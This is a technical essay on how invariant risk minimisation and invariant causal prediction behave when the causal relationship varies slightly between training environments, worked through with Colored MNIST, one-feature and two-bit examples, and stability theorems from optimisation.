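# How invariant predictors behave when the invariant relationship itself shifts slightly across environments

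## Environments, invariant predictors and what a slight shift means

Invariant prediction is an approach in statistics and machine learning to building models that work on data that differ from their training data. It needs training data from several environments. An environment is one source or condition of data collection (a hospital, a country, a year) with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. The learner keeps only the relationships between X and Y that are the same in all the training environments, on the reasoning that these will probably hold in a new environment too. The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a general training principle. The theory behind IRM mostly assumes that the relationship is exactly the same in every environment. In practice it usually varies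 a little, and it is not obvious whether a method that relies on this assumption then gets slightly worse or stops working.

The standard example is a classifier for pictures of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by separating green pictures from beige ones. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but whose relationship to the label changes between environments. The animal's shape is a causal feature, one that helps determine the label and whose relationship to it should be stable. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) points out that a person who labels a cow looks at the animal and ignores the field. Now suppose the pictures come from two countries, and that cows stand on grass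 in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. This difference is evidence that the link between grass and cows is unstable, and it is lost if the two collections are shuffled together.

Ordinary training does exactly this shuffling. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the n training examples and picks the predictor f with the lowest average loss ℓ:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

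ERM is sound when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. It does not protect against a change of environment, because it gives weight to any feature that lowers the pooled loss, whether or not that feature is stable. Write Rₑ(f) for the expected loss of f in environment e. Invariance methods are instead meant to find a predictor f whose largest Rₑ(f) is small over all environments e where the model might be used, including those absent from training.

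### From testing for invariance to IRM

Before IRM, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) used several environments to find causal features. Their paper, *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). They assume that some set of input variables predicts Y with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every environment. The direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that nothing intervenes on Y itself. ICP tests every subset of the variables for this property and reports the variables common to all the subsets that pass. If each test has significance level α, the reported variables all belong to the true set with probability at least 1 − α. When the mechanism behind Y changes between environments, a powerful enough test rejects the true set. It may well reject every other set too, and ICP then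 reports no variables, which avoids a false claim but doesn't help predict Y.

Testing subsets is feasible for a table with a dozen named variables. For images it is hopeless, since the number of subsets grows exponentially and no single pixel is a cause of the label in any useful sense. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the choice of variables by a learned representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into features, with a classifier w on top of it. IRM is the following constrained problem:

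minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w is an optimal classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e

The constraint requires a single classifier w on the features Φ(X) to be optimal in every training environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier amounts to the expected label given the features, so the constraint holds exactly when E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is equal across the training environments for every feature value h that occurs in them. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) states this equivalence as a lemma for the case where w may be any function. If w need only be the best among linear classifiers, more representations satisfy the constraint. That version is called linear-constraint IRM here.

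Either version has an optimisation problem nested inside each environment's constraint, which makes it very hard to solve for a neural network. The practical substitute, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself and reduces w to a dummy multiplier with the fixed value 1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

The gradient in the second term is the rate at which the loss in environment e would change if all of the model's outputs were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. A gradient of zero means that no small rescaling would improve the predictions in that environment. A large gradient means that the outputs there are too extreme or not extreme enough. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the penalty as a measure of how much the representation could gain by locally scaling itself. The weight λ controls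 the tradeoff between accuracy and invariance. At λ = 0 only the training loss is left, as in ERM, and a larger λ penalizes departures from invariance more heavily. Because the penalty only checks for rescaling, it is a much weaker requirement than equality of the conditional expectations.

A small regression example from the 2019 paper shows what the penalty detects. The cause X₁ has variance σ², the target is Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², and X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1 is an effect of Y. One training environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives about 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, so for any nonzero multiple of X₂, rescaling would improve the prediction in at least one environment. The penalty is therefore zero on X₁ and positive on X₂. ERM still puts most of its weight on X₂,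 because X₂ tracks Y more closely than X₁ does. The paper argues that a new environment may change X₂ in any way, for example by setting it to a million, which would make the pooled regression wildly wrong but leave the regression on X₁ unaffected.

### Colored MNIST

Much of the argument about IRM depends on Colored MNIST, a synthetic task from the same paper. The task turns MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, into a binary problem. Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get 1. The experimenter flips this label with probability η = 0.25 to obtain the final label, then colours the image red or green so that the colour does not match the final label with probability p. In the two training environments, p is 0.2 and 0.1. In the test environment it is 0.9, so the colour that usually went with one label in training now usually goes with the other.

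The digit's shape is the causal feature and the colour is the spurious one. The training environments have a colour gap |p₁ − p₂| of 0.1 and a shape-noise gap |η₁ − η₂| of zero, where shape noise is how often the label disagrees with the shape.

ERM relies on colour because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the pooled training data. Shape alone gives the right label 75% of the time, while colour alone gives it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% in the pooled data. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so their contributions to the log-odds of the label add up. Shape contributes about ±1.10 (the logarithm of 0.75/0.25) and colour about ±1.73 (the logarithm of 0.85/0.15), so colour outweighs shape whenever the two disagree. The best rule on the pooled data is therefore to predict from colour alone, which is right 85% of the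 time in training and 10% at test.

The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained behaved much as this calculation suggests. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. No rule based on shape and colour can beat 85% in the pooled population, so the excess presumably comes from memorised images. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A network that saw only greyscale images reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test, and the theoretical ceiling for any predictor that ignores colour is 75%.

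In this design the relationship between shape and label is exactly the same in all three environments, and newer tests often keep that feature. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) added artificial shortcuts to three text-classification datasets, using three mechanisms. They varied only the strength of the shortcut between environments and kept the relationship between the text and the task fixed. When they reversed the shortcut at test time, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that IRM can reject a shortcut when its central assumption is true. The results don't show what happens when the assumption is slightly false, which may matter for IRM's mixed record elsewhere. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, concedes that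 the empirical evidence for its superiority over ERM was limited.

### Two ways for a causal relationship to shift

A relationship is approximately invariant if the expected label, given the causal feature, differs only slightly between environments. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Lopez-Paz quotes, counts a generalisation as invariant if it holds to an appropriate level of approximation across the relevant changes. For a statistical method, however, the kind of small difference matters.

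In a regression where Y = γX + noise and X is the cause, the environments may differ in the noise or in γ, the size of the effect. The noise differs if, for example, one laboratory has worse instruments than the other, so that Y scatters more widely around the same line. The effect differs if a drug lowers blood pressure by ten points per dose in one population and by nine in another. If only the noise differs, γX is still the best prediction from X in both environments, though it is less accurate in one of them, but if γ differs, no single prediction rule is best in both.

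The 2019 paper calls an intervention valid, meaning that it produces an environment the theory covers, if it leaves the causal graph free of cycles, leaves E[Y | causes of Y] unchanged and keeps the variance of Y given its causes within a finite range. The noise variance may therefore change between environments. ICP is stricter, since it requires the same noise distribution in every environment. The regression with X₁ and X₂ above satisfies IRM's assumption but violates ICP's, because the variance of the noise in Y doubles between the environments. According to *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024), invariant learning methods in general require the conditional expectation to be invariant, and some also require the whole conditional distribution to stay fixed.

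This tolerance of noise disappears for a binary label, because the probability of a 1 fixes both the label's mean and its variance. In Colored MNIST, where η is the flip rate, the expected label is 1 − η for the digits 5 to 9 and η for the digits 0 to 4. If the flip rate differs between environments, so does the expected label given the shape. Careless annotation in one environment, which would only add scatter to a regression target, therefore breaks IRM's assumption in a classification task. A different flip rate also changes the effect size that a logistic classifier estimates, because the best coefficient on the shape is the logarithm of (1 − η)/η.

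Suppose that η₁ = 0.225 and η₂ = 0.275, a shape-noise gap of 0.05. The best yes-or-no decision from the shape is to answer 1 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0 for the rest, in both environments and for any flip rates below 0.5. It is right 77.5% of the time in the first environment and 72.5% in the second. Someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to give up the shape. But the best log-odds are about ±1.24 in the first environment and ±0.97 in the second, so no single classifier on top of the shape is optimal in both. Taken literally, the IRM constraint therefore excludes the shape just as it excludes the colour, and it would do so even if the gap were 0.001. If the two labels are equally common, a representation that discards all information and always gives even odds still satisfies the constraint.

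IRMv1 replaces the constraint with a penalty that does depend on the size of a violation. With the shape's log-odds at the compromise value of 1.10, the gradient has a magnitude of about 0.027 in each environment, with opposite signs. For a predictor that uses colour alone, at its pooled value of 1.73, the magnitude is about 0.087. The penalty squares the gradient, so it is about ten times as large for colour as for shape. Whether the trained network still uses shape also depends on λ and on what other predictors it could build from both features.

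So there are reasons to expect either abrupt or gradual failure. Arjovsky and colleagues expected IRM to tolerate mild violations, and Choe and colleagues later tested this on Colored MNIST with unequal label noise. The form of the penalty can matter a great deal. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) analysed a simplified model and found that some invariance penalties remove a feature completely once the penalty passes a finite strength, while others shrink the feature's weight continuously without reaching zero. They varied the strength of the penalty, not the size of the shift. But in their formula the strength appears only as a multiple of the feature's sensitivity to the environment, so increasing that sensitivity should have the same effect as strengthening the penalty if everything else is held fixed.

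Let δ be the largest difference between training environments in the expected label given the causal feature, and let f(δ) be the predictor a method learns from their data. Assume that at δ = 0 the method succeeds and f(0) relies on the causal feature alone. As δ grows from zero, f(δ) may move away from f(0) continuously or jump. If it moves continuously, its distance from f(0) may grow in proportion to δ, more slowly (like δ²), or so steeply at the start (like √δ) that even a slight shift does real damage.

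## The argument that approximate invariance gives approximately invariant solutions

Arjovsky and colleagues expected f(δ) to change continuously. At the end of their theory for linear models, they remark that "IRM is a differentiable function with respect to the covariances of the training environments". They conclude that IRM should return an approximately invariant solution when the data follow an approximately invariant model, and that it is therefore robust to mild misspecification. They contrast it with causal discovery methods that threshold a hypothesis test, where a small change in the data can turn acceptance into rejection. They give no theorem or bound to support the remark. Their synthetic experiments add a hidden variable as a form of misspecification but don't vary the strength of the causal effect across environments.

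The premise is easy to confirm for a linear predictor v with squared loss. Write Σₑ for the matrix E[XXᵀ] and uₑ for the vector E[XY] in environment e. The IRMv1 objective is then

Σₑ [ vᵀΣₑv − 2vᵀuₑ + E[Y²] + 4λ(vᵀΣₑv − vᵀuₑ)² ]

This is a polynomial in v and in the covariances, so a small change in the data changes its value at any fixed v only slightly. But the conclusion is about the v that minimises the objective, and a small change in the objective's values does not guarantee a small change in that v.

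### Why the penalty is smooth

The smoothness was a deliberate choice, made so that gradient descent could work. Suppose w is a linear classifier on a representation Φ, and wₑ is the best such classifier in environment e. An obvious measure of how badly w violates the IRM constraint is the squared distance between the two:

D_dist = ‖w − wₑ‖²

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on their regression example, in which X₁ causes Y and X₂ is an effect of Y. They used the representation (X₁, cX₂) with w = (1, 0), where c scales the spurious feature X₂. At c = 0 only the cause remains, so w is optimal and the penalty D_dist is zero. When c is small but nonzero, the optimal classifier still uses X₂ and compensates for its small scale with a large coefficient. In the environment with σ² = 10 that coefficient is 0.909/c, which makes D_dist about 83 at c = 0.1 and about 8,265 at c = 0.01. The penalty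 is therefore discontinuous at the solution the method is meant to find, and minimising it from any other value of c moves c away from that solution. Regularising the regression did not fix this.

The enormous coefficients come from inverting the features' covariance matrix. Undoing the inversion gives the alternative

D_lin = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

which measures how far w is from satisfying the normal equations, the linear equations that define a least-squares solution. In the same example D_lin equals 100c², so it is 1 at c = 0.1, 0.01 at c = 0.01 and falls smoothly to zero. It is zero exactly when w is optimal. For squared loss the gradient penalty in IRMv1 is D_lin multiplied by four, and the gradient form extends it to other losses.

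D_lin thus solves a problem about the representation by giving a slightly wrong Φ a slightly positive penalty. It is also smooth in the data, which is the property the robustness claim relies on. But Arjovsky and colleagues caution that D_lin is not convex for general Φ, and a smooth function that isn't convex can have several separate local minima.

### From a smooth objective to a stable minimiser

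Parametric optimisation is the study of how minimisers respond to changes in the problem. Still (2018), in *Lectures on Parametric Optimization*, gives the rule of thumb that the minimum value may be a smoother function of the parameter than the minimiser is. In his introductory example, the minimiser moves along a straight line as the parameter grows and stops when it meets a constraint, while the minimum value changes without a kink. The irregularity can be worse when the objective has two valleys, because a small change in the data can raise the floor of one and lower that of the other. The minimiser can then jump from one valley to the other, even though no part of the objective has changed much.

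Two standard theorems give conditions under which the minimiser changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Here J(v, δ) denotes the objective, with λ held at a fixed finite value.

The implicit function theorem applies to a point v₀ where the gradient of J in v is zero at δ = 0. It requires J to be twice continuously differentiable and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in v, to be non-singular at v₀. For each small δ, J then has exactly one stationary point near v₀, and this point moves differentiably with δ. Its rate of change at δ = 0 is minus the inverse Hessian times the derivative of the gradient with respect to δ. If the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that J curves upwards in every direction, the stationary point remains a local minimum. The theorem only covers points near v₀, so it cannot rule out that another minimum farther away has become lower.

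Without the condition on the Hessian, a small change in the objective can move the minimum much further. The function x⁴ has its minimum at 0, where the second derivative is zero. Adding a small linear tilt, −0.001x, moves the minimum to about 0.063, which is 63 times the size of the tilt. *Variational Sufficiency and Solution Stability in Optimization* (2026) distinguishes differentiable from continuous dependence, and reserves the word "stability" for a property stronger than continuous dependence, that the solution moves by at most a constant times the change in the parameter. *Primal-Dual Stability in Local Optimality* (2024) cites the result that, for a smooth unconstrained problem, a local minimum is stable in this sense against small tilts if and only if the Hessian there is positive definite.

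Berge's maximum theorem, which also applies to minimisation, concerns global minimisers and does not require derivatives. It requires J to be continuous in v and δ together, and v to range over a closed and bounded set that varies continuously with δ. The minimum value is then continuous in δ, and any limit of minimisers is a minimiser of the limiting problem. If v₀ is the only global minimiser at δ = 0, every global minimiser for small enough δ must be close to v₀. If two minimisers tie at some δ, the minimiser can jump there. The theorem does not give the rate at which minimisers approach v₀ or specify how small δ has to be.

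So Arjovsky and colleagues' conclusion is correct near δ = 0 if λ is fixed and finite, the minimiser at δ = 0 is unique and v stays within bounds. Showing that the minimiser moves in proportion to δ also requires a non-singular Hessian. If v is the weights of a neural network, both uniqueness and non-singularity fail. In a network with ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every prediction unchanged, so minimisers form continuous families and the Hessian is singular along them. The predictions could still be stable, but neither theorem establishes this.

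### One feature whose effect varies

The size of the safe region is easiest to see in an example with one feature. The calculation is the author's own. The feature X has mean zero and variance 1. Its effect on Y is 1 + δ in one environment and 1 − δ in the other, with the same noise in both. The predictor is v·X and the loss is squared error. There is no spurious feature, and the best v for predicting Y in a similar environment is close to 1.

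Under the hard IRM constraint, v·X must need no rescaling in either environment, so that

v(v − 1 − δ) = 0 and v(v − 1 + δ) = 0

If δ = 0, both v = 0 and v = 1 satisfy this, and IRM selects v = 1 because its loss is lower. For every δ > 0, only v = 0 satisfies it, so even the slightest violation moves the solution from 1 to 0. Berge's theorem doesn't apply because the set of permitted predictors is itself discontinuous at δ = 0.

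This is a special case of a geometric picture in the 2019 paper. With squared loss and several features, each environment's constraint defines an ellipsoid of permitted predictors, and all the ellipsoids pass through the origin, v = 0. After a slight shift, they may no longer meet at the causal predictor, but they always meet at the origin. With more features, they may also still meet near the causal predictor, at a point that relies slightly on a spurious feature. The exact solutions of a two-bit model in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) are relevant to that case.

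IRMv1 softens the constraint. The gradient of the loss in an environment with effect γ, taken with respect to the dummy multiplier, is 2v(v − γ). Adding up the losses and penalties for the two environments, halving the total and dropping the constant noise term leaves

J(v) = ((v − 1)² + δ²)(1 + 4λv²)

At δ = 0 this objective is zero at v = 1 and positive elsewhere, so the minimiser is unique. The second derivative at v = 1 is 2(1 + 4λ), which is positive. Both theorems therefore apply, and the minimum near 1 moves to roughly 1 − δ² when λ is large. If the effect varies by 10% either way, the coefficient changes by only about 1%. On this evidence, the 2019 claim looks better supported than its original presentation suggested.

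The trouble is the other valley. At v = 0 the penalty vanishes whatever the value of δ, and J = 1 + δ². At v = 1 the penalty multiplies the unavoidable disagreement between the environments, and J = δ²(1 + 4λ). The two are equal when 4λδ² = 1. A short piece of algebra makes the comparison exact:

J(v) − J(1 − v) = (1 − 2v)(1 − 4λδ²)

If δ is below 1/(2√λ), any v below 1/2 has a higher J than 1 − v, so the global minimum is above 1/2. If δ is above this threshold, the global minimum is below 1/2. When λ > 1, J has two separate minima at the threshold, and the solution jumps from one to the other as δ crosses it. When λ ≤ 1, the minimiser moves continuously through 1/2.

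With λ = 100, the jump comes at δ = 0.05, where v goes from 0.9975 to 0.0025. The average squared error in excess of the noise rises about 400-fold, from about 0.0025 to about 0.998. With λ = 10,000, the jump comes at δ = 0.005, where the effect is 1.005 in one environment and 0.995 in the other. The table gives the resulting coefficients.

| δ | Hard constraint | Global minimum, λ = 100 | Global minimum, λ = 10,000 | Local minimum near 1, very large λ |
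|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.998 | below 0.01 | 0.998 |
| 0.06 | 0 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 0.3 | 0 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.882 |
| 0.4 | 0 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | none |

For any fixed λ, the solution is continuous at δ = 0, as the 2019 paper predicted. But if δ is fixed above zero, the solution tends to 0 as λ grows, because the penalised problem approaches the constrained one. The amount of misspecification that counts as "mild" therefore depends on λ, and becomes ten times smaller when λ increases a hundredfold.

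A small λ would avoid the jump here, but only because this example has no spurious feature. In the regression with X₁ and X₂, the causal predictor v = (1, 0) does not minimise the IRMv1 objective at any finite λ, because the penalty is flat at that point while the training loss still falls if v puts some weight on X₂. Getting close to the causal predictor takes a large λ, but a large λ also makes the method sensitive to variation in the causal effect. The right λ balances these two errors and depends on how much the causal effect varies, which is usually unknown.

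### What training finds

Gradient descent goes downhill from wherever it starts and may never reach the global minimum. When λ is very large, the last column of the table is the solution

v = (3 + √(1 − 8δ²))/4

This local minimum persists well after it stops being the global one. It is at v = 0.990 for δ = 0.1 and v = 0.882 for δ = 0.3, and it disappears only when δ passes 0.354, where v = 0.75. ERM's solution in this example is v = 1 for every δ. Starting from ERM and then switching on a large penalty will therefore give a coefficient that declines gradually as δ increases to about 0.35, then collapses. With λ = 100, the global optimum jumps at a seventh of that δ.

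Starting with a small coefficient under a full-strength penalty can also lead to failure, even when the invariance is perfect. With λ = 100 and no shift, there is a second local minimum at v = 0.0025, and gradient descent with small steps ends there from any positive start below about 0.497. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is sensitive to initialisation. A smooth curve of accuracy against δ is therefore weak evidence about the objective, and so is a sudden drop, because either may come from the training schedule.

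Computational hardness is a deeper reason to expect a gap between the ideal solution and the trained one. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial set of variables has regression coefficients that agree across environments, even for a linear model and two environments. No efficient algorithm can therefore solve every case unless P = NP. This result concerns the choice of variables, not IRMv1 itself. But they also point out that earlier methods that penalise departures from exact invariance have guarantees only for the global minimiser, which those methods either find by exhaustive search or approximate by gradient descent without a guarantee.

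One way out is a penalty that leaves the objective convex. As Still explains, every local minimum of a convex function is global, and a strictly convex function has at most one. Berge's theorem then rules out jumps, provided that the objective itself varies continuously with the data and its minimisers stay bounded. In place of the squared gradient, Gu and colleagues add to the pooled squared error a term

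γ Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|

where βⱼ is the coefficient of variable j, and the weight wⱼ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when that variable is included. Where their conditions for identifying the causal solution hold, raising γ moves the estimate continuously from the pooled least-squares solution to the causal one. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) instead penalises the difference in risk between two environments, and keeps this difference convex by requiring one environment to be at least as variable as the other. IRMv1 makes no such demand, and has no such protection.

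A convex method can still remove a useful feature. Suppose the penalty weight on the single feature above is δ, the standard deviation of its effect across the two environments. The minimiser under an absolute-value penalty is then 1 − γδ/2 until it reaches zero at δ = 2/γ. With γ = 10, the coefficient falls to 0.75 at δ = 0.05 and to zero at δ = 0.2. IRMv1's local minimum hardly moves over that range. The convex method has a larger error at small δ, but its coefficient shrinks steadily, which gives ample warning before the feature is lost.

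A finite penalty can also be chosen for its own sake, rather than as an approximation to an infinite one. Gu and colleagues show that for any fixed γ their estimate has the best worst-case performance over a bounded set of possible environments. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) has a similar result for a penalty that compares risk across reweighted versions of the data. At finite λ this penalty protects against a limited range of reweightings, and it enforces invariant risk only as λ tends to infinity. Arjovsky and colleagues offer no such interpretation of IRMv1 at finite λ. Later work on approximately satisfied constraints addresses the separate question of what a small but nonzero penalty permits.

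### ICP under small violations

The contrast in the 2019 paper refers to methods like ICP, which tests every set of variables for invariance. In the single-feature example, with noise of variance 1, n examples per environment and δ = 0.05, the two regression slopes differ by 0.1, and the standard error of the difference is √(2/n). By the author's calculation, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equality about 11% of the time with 100 examples per environment, 61% with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000. The test has a 50% chance of rejecting when δ is about 1.4/√n.

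For any one dataset the decision is abrupt, as Arjovsky and colleagues said. Averaged over datasets it is gradual, because the probability of rejection rises smoothly with δ. The tolerance shrinks as the number of examples grows, in the same way that IRMv1's shrinks as λ grows. An analyst can choose λ, but nobody wants to discard data to make a test less sensitive. ICP's successes in real applications may depend on this limited sensitivity. Peters and colleagues illustrate the method with gene-knockout data and describe one gene whose relationship to another satisfies invariance "at least approximately". A failure to reject cannot establish more than approximate invariance.

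With enough data, then, a small violation makes the true causal set fail. If every other set fails too, ICP returns the empty set and so reports no false causes. If some wrong set passes, Peters and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the reported variables are still all direct or indirect causes of Y with high probability.

Adding environments makes ICP more likely to return an empty answer. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) recommends heterogeneous environments because they help ICP reject sets that violate invariance. But if the causal relationship varies slightly in every environment, they also help ICP reject the causal set. Peters and colleagues suggest a relaxation that accepts a set if it is invariant in all but a few environments. This would help if one laboratory had made an error, but not if every hospital's patients responded a little differently.

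The guarantee that survives is weaker than it may seem, because a procedure can meet it without looking at the data. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) includes such a procedure as an experimental baseline. It returns the empty set with probability 1 − α and otherwise names a variable at random, so it respects the same error limit as ICP. The guarantee also depends on how the result is defined when every set has failed and there is nothing left to intersect. Peters and colleagues define it as the empty set. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) defines it as the set of all variables, on the grounds that a variable should be excluded only if some set without it has passed. Under that definition, the same slight violation would produce a list that includes every spurious feature.

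ICP's empty answer is also ambiguous, because ICP returns it both when every set fails and when the environments are so alike that the empty set passes. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by checking the confidence region for the coefficients. This region is the union of the regions for the sets that passed, so it is empty only if none did. An empty region shows that the invariance assumption is false, but not by how much.

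The value of an empty answer depends on the purpose. A biologist deciding which gene to knock out next loses little from an empty answer and might lose months from a wrong one. For prediction, the empty set means using no features at all, which in the one-feature example is v = 0, the same predictor that the hard IRM constraint produces. In the 2019 paper's synthetic experiments, ICP made small errors on the non-causal weights and large ones on the causal weights. Half of those set-ups violated ICP's assumptions, though, because the noise variance of Y differed between environments by a factor of up to 625. Still, a user who gets an empty confidence region can at least see that something is wrong, whereas IRMv1 returns a coefficient of 0.0025 with no warning.

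## Exact solutions in a two-bit model of Colored MNIST

With one feature, the hard IRM constraint leaves only the zero predictor as soon as the feature's effect varies. Adding a spurious feature changes this, because the instability of one feature can then cancel that of the other. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, by Kamath, Tangella, Sutherland and Srebro, reduces each image in Colored MNIST to two bits, which makes the model small enough to solve exactly. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the shape bit X₁ disagrees with Y with probability η, and the colour bit X₂ disagrees with Y with probability p, independently of X₁ given Y. (The paper's notation for η and p is α and β.) An environment is a pair (η, p), and a predictor is four numbers, one for each combination of bits. The calculations use the true probabilities, so any failure comes from the objective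 and not from a shortage of data or a badly trained network.

The loss is half the squared error, so the best prediction is the expected label, and always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.5. With the usual settings of η = 0.25 and training values of p = 0.1 and 0.2, ERM outputs 0.89 if both bits are +1, and −0.31 if the shape is +1 and the colour is −1. Reversing both bits reverses the sign of the output, so ERM's decisions follow colour, as before. IRM outputs 0.5 if the shape is +1 and −0.5 if it is −1. These are the expected labels given the shape alone, 1 − 2η and its negative. At p = 0.9, ERM has a loss of 0.985, almost twice that of always predicting 0, while IRM's loss is 0.375, the same as in training. Linear-constraint IRM finds the same predictor as unrestricted IRM here, so the simplification appears harmless at these settings.

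### A failure under exact invariance

Kamath and colleagues then set η to 0.1 in every environment and train on p = 0.2 and p = 0.25, so shape now predicts the label better than colour does. The relationship between shape and label is still exactly invariant.

| Predictor | Both bits +1 | Shape +1, colour −1 | Loss at p = 0.2 | Loss at p = 0.25 | Loss at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
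| Unrestricted IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear-constraint IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear-constraint IRM relies on colour more than ERM does, and does worse than ERM when colour reverses. (The paper prints 0.28 for ERM's loss at p = 0.9, but the predictor it gives has a loss of 0.30. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, also get 0.30.)

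For a predictor f, the linear constraint requires only that the mean of f² equal the mean of f·Y in each environment, so overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. When both bits are +1, the expected label is 0.946 in one environment and 0.929 in the other, and linear-constraint IRM outputs 0.956, which is slightly too high. When the bits conflict, the expected label in the direction of the shape is 0.385 or 0.5, depending on the environment, and the output is 0.294, which is too low. The two errors cancel in both environments. An unrestricted classifier could correct each output separately, so this predictor would fail the unrestricted constraint.

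Adding more environments of the same kind does not help. If η is fixed, the gradient in the constraint is a linear function of p, so a predictor that satisfies the constraint at two values of p satisfies it at all of them. Kamath and colleagues find that linear-constraint IRM yields the same colour-reliant predictor however many environments they add with p below 0.28. They also report a closed-form solution by Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, which shows that the extra solutions exist only if η is below 0.146 or above 0.854, so they do not exist at the usual η of 0.25. With logistic loss, similar failures occur for η below 0.077. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the failing settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. This failure is milder than the theory predicts, but it still removes IRMv1's usual advantage.

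*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) offers a repair that combines the linear constraint with the condition from V-REx, a method that favours equal losses across the training environments. The shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both environments, but the added condition excludes the colour-reliant predictor because its losses are unequal. This repair also depends on exact invariance. If η were 0.225 in one environment and 0.275 in the other, the predictor 0.5·X₁ would have unequal losses of 0.35 and 0.40.

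An experiment in which IRM does worse than ERM therefore does not establish that the causal relationship shifted, because the linear constraint can produce that result without a shift when η is near 0.1.

### Letting the shape noise differ

The calculation in this part is the author's own. It returns to p = 0.2 and 0.1 with an average η of 0.25, where linear-constraint IRM works perfectly under exact invariance, and lets η differ between the two environments. Like Kamath and colleagues, it considers odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both bits do. Two numbers describe such a predictor. Let a be the output when both bits are +1, and b the output when the shape is +1 and the colour −1. Let s = (1 − η)(1 − p) + ηp be the probability that the two bits agree. The linear constraint in an environment is then

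s·a² + (1 − s)·b² = (1 − η − p)·a + (p − η)·b

The left side is the mean of f² and the right side is the mean of f·Y. Each environment's equation describes an ellipse through the origin, and a predictor is feasible only if it lies on both ellipses.

The two ellipses meet at the origin. They must also meet elsewhere unless they only touch there, because closed curves that cross once must cross again. With these settings, they meet at exactly one other point. The loss at any feasible point is (1 − mean of f²)/2, so every nonzero solution has a lower loss than the zero predictor. Linear-constraint IRM therefore picks the second meeting point, which is the shape-only predictor (0.5, 0.5) when the shape-noise gap is zero and moves away from it as the gap grows.

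Where it moves depends on which environment has the noisier shape. The table gives losses for a test environment with η = 0.25 and p = 0.9.

| Shape-noise gap | (a, b), shape noisier where colour is weaker | Test loss | (a, b), shape noisier where colour is stronger | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.38 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | (0.33, 0.48) | 0.33 | (0.64, 0.44) | 0.44 |
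| 0.02 | (0.21, 0.41) | 0.33 | (0.73, 0.37) | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | (0.04, 0.15) | 0.42 | (0.83, 0.21) | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | (−0.01, −0.15) | 0.60 | (0.88, 0.08) | 0.70 |

Suppose first that shape is noisier where colour is weaker, for example η = 0.275 with p = 0.2 and η = 0.225 with p = 0.1. This might happen if one environment has worse data, so that both features are less informative there. The predictor's outputs then shrink quickly as the gap grows. The output when both bits are +1 falls from 0.50 to 0.21 at a gap of 0.02 and is almost zero at 0.05. All the outputs reach zero at a gap of 1/14, or about 0.071.

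The test loss understates this damage. It even falls at first, because the solution puts a negative weight on colour, which happens to help when the test environment reverses colour. The average training loss shows the damage more clearly. It rises from 0.375 to 0.425 at a gap of 0.01, 0.459 at 0.02 and 0.496 at 0.05, where the predictor is hardly better than always answering 0.

If shape is noisier where colour is stronger, the predictor stays confident but relies increasingly on colour. At a gap of 0.02, its test loss is already about the same as the zero predictor's. Yet the average training loss falls from 0.375 to 0.262 as the gap grows to 0.05, so a user who looked only at the training data would see a better fit, a satisfied constraint and no sign of a problem.

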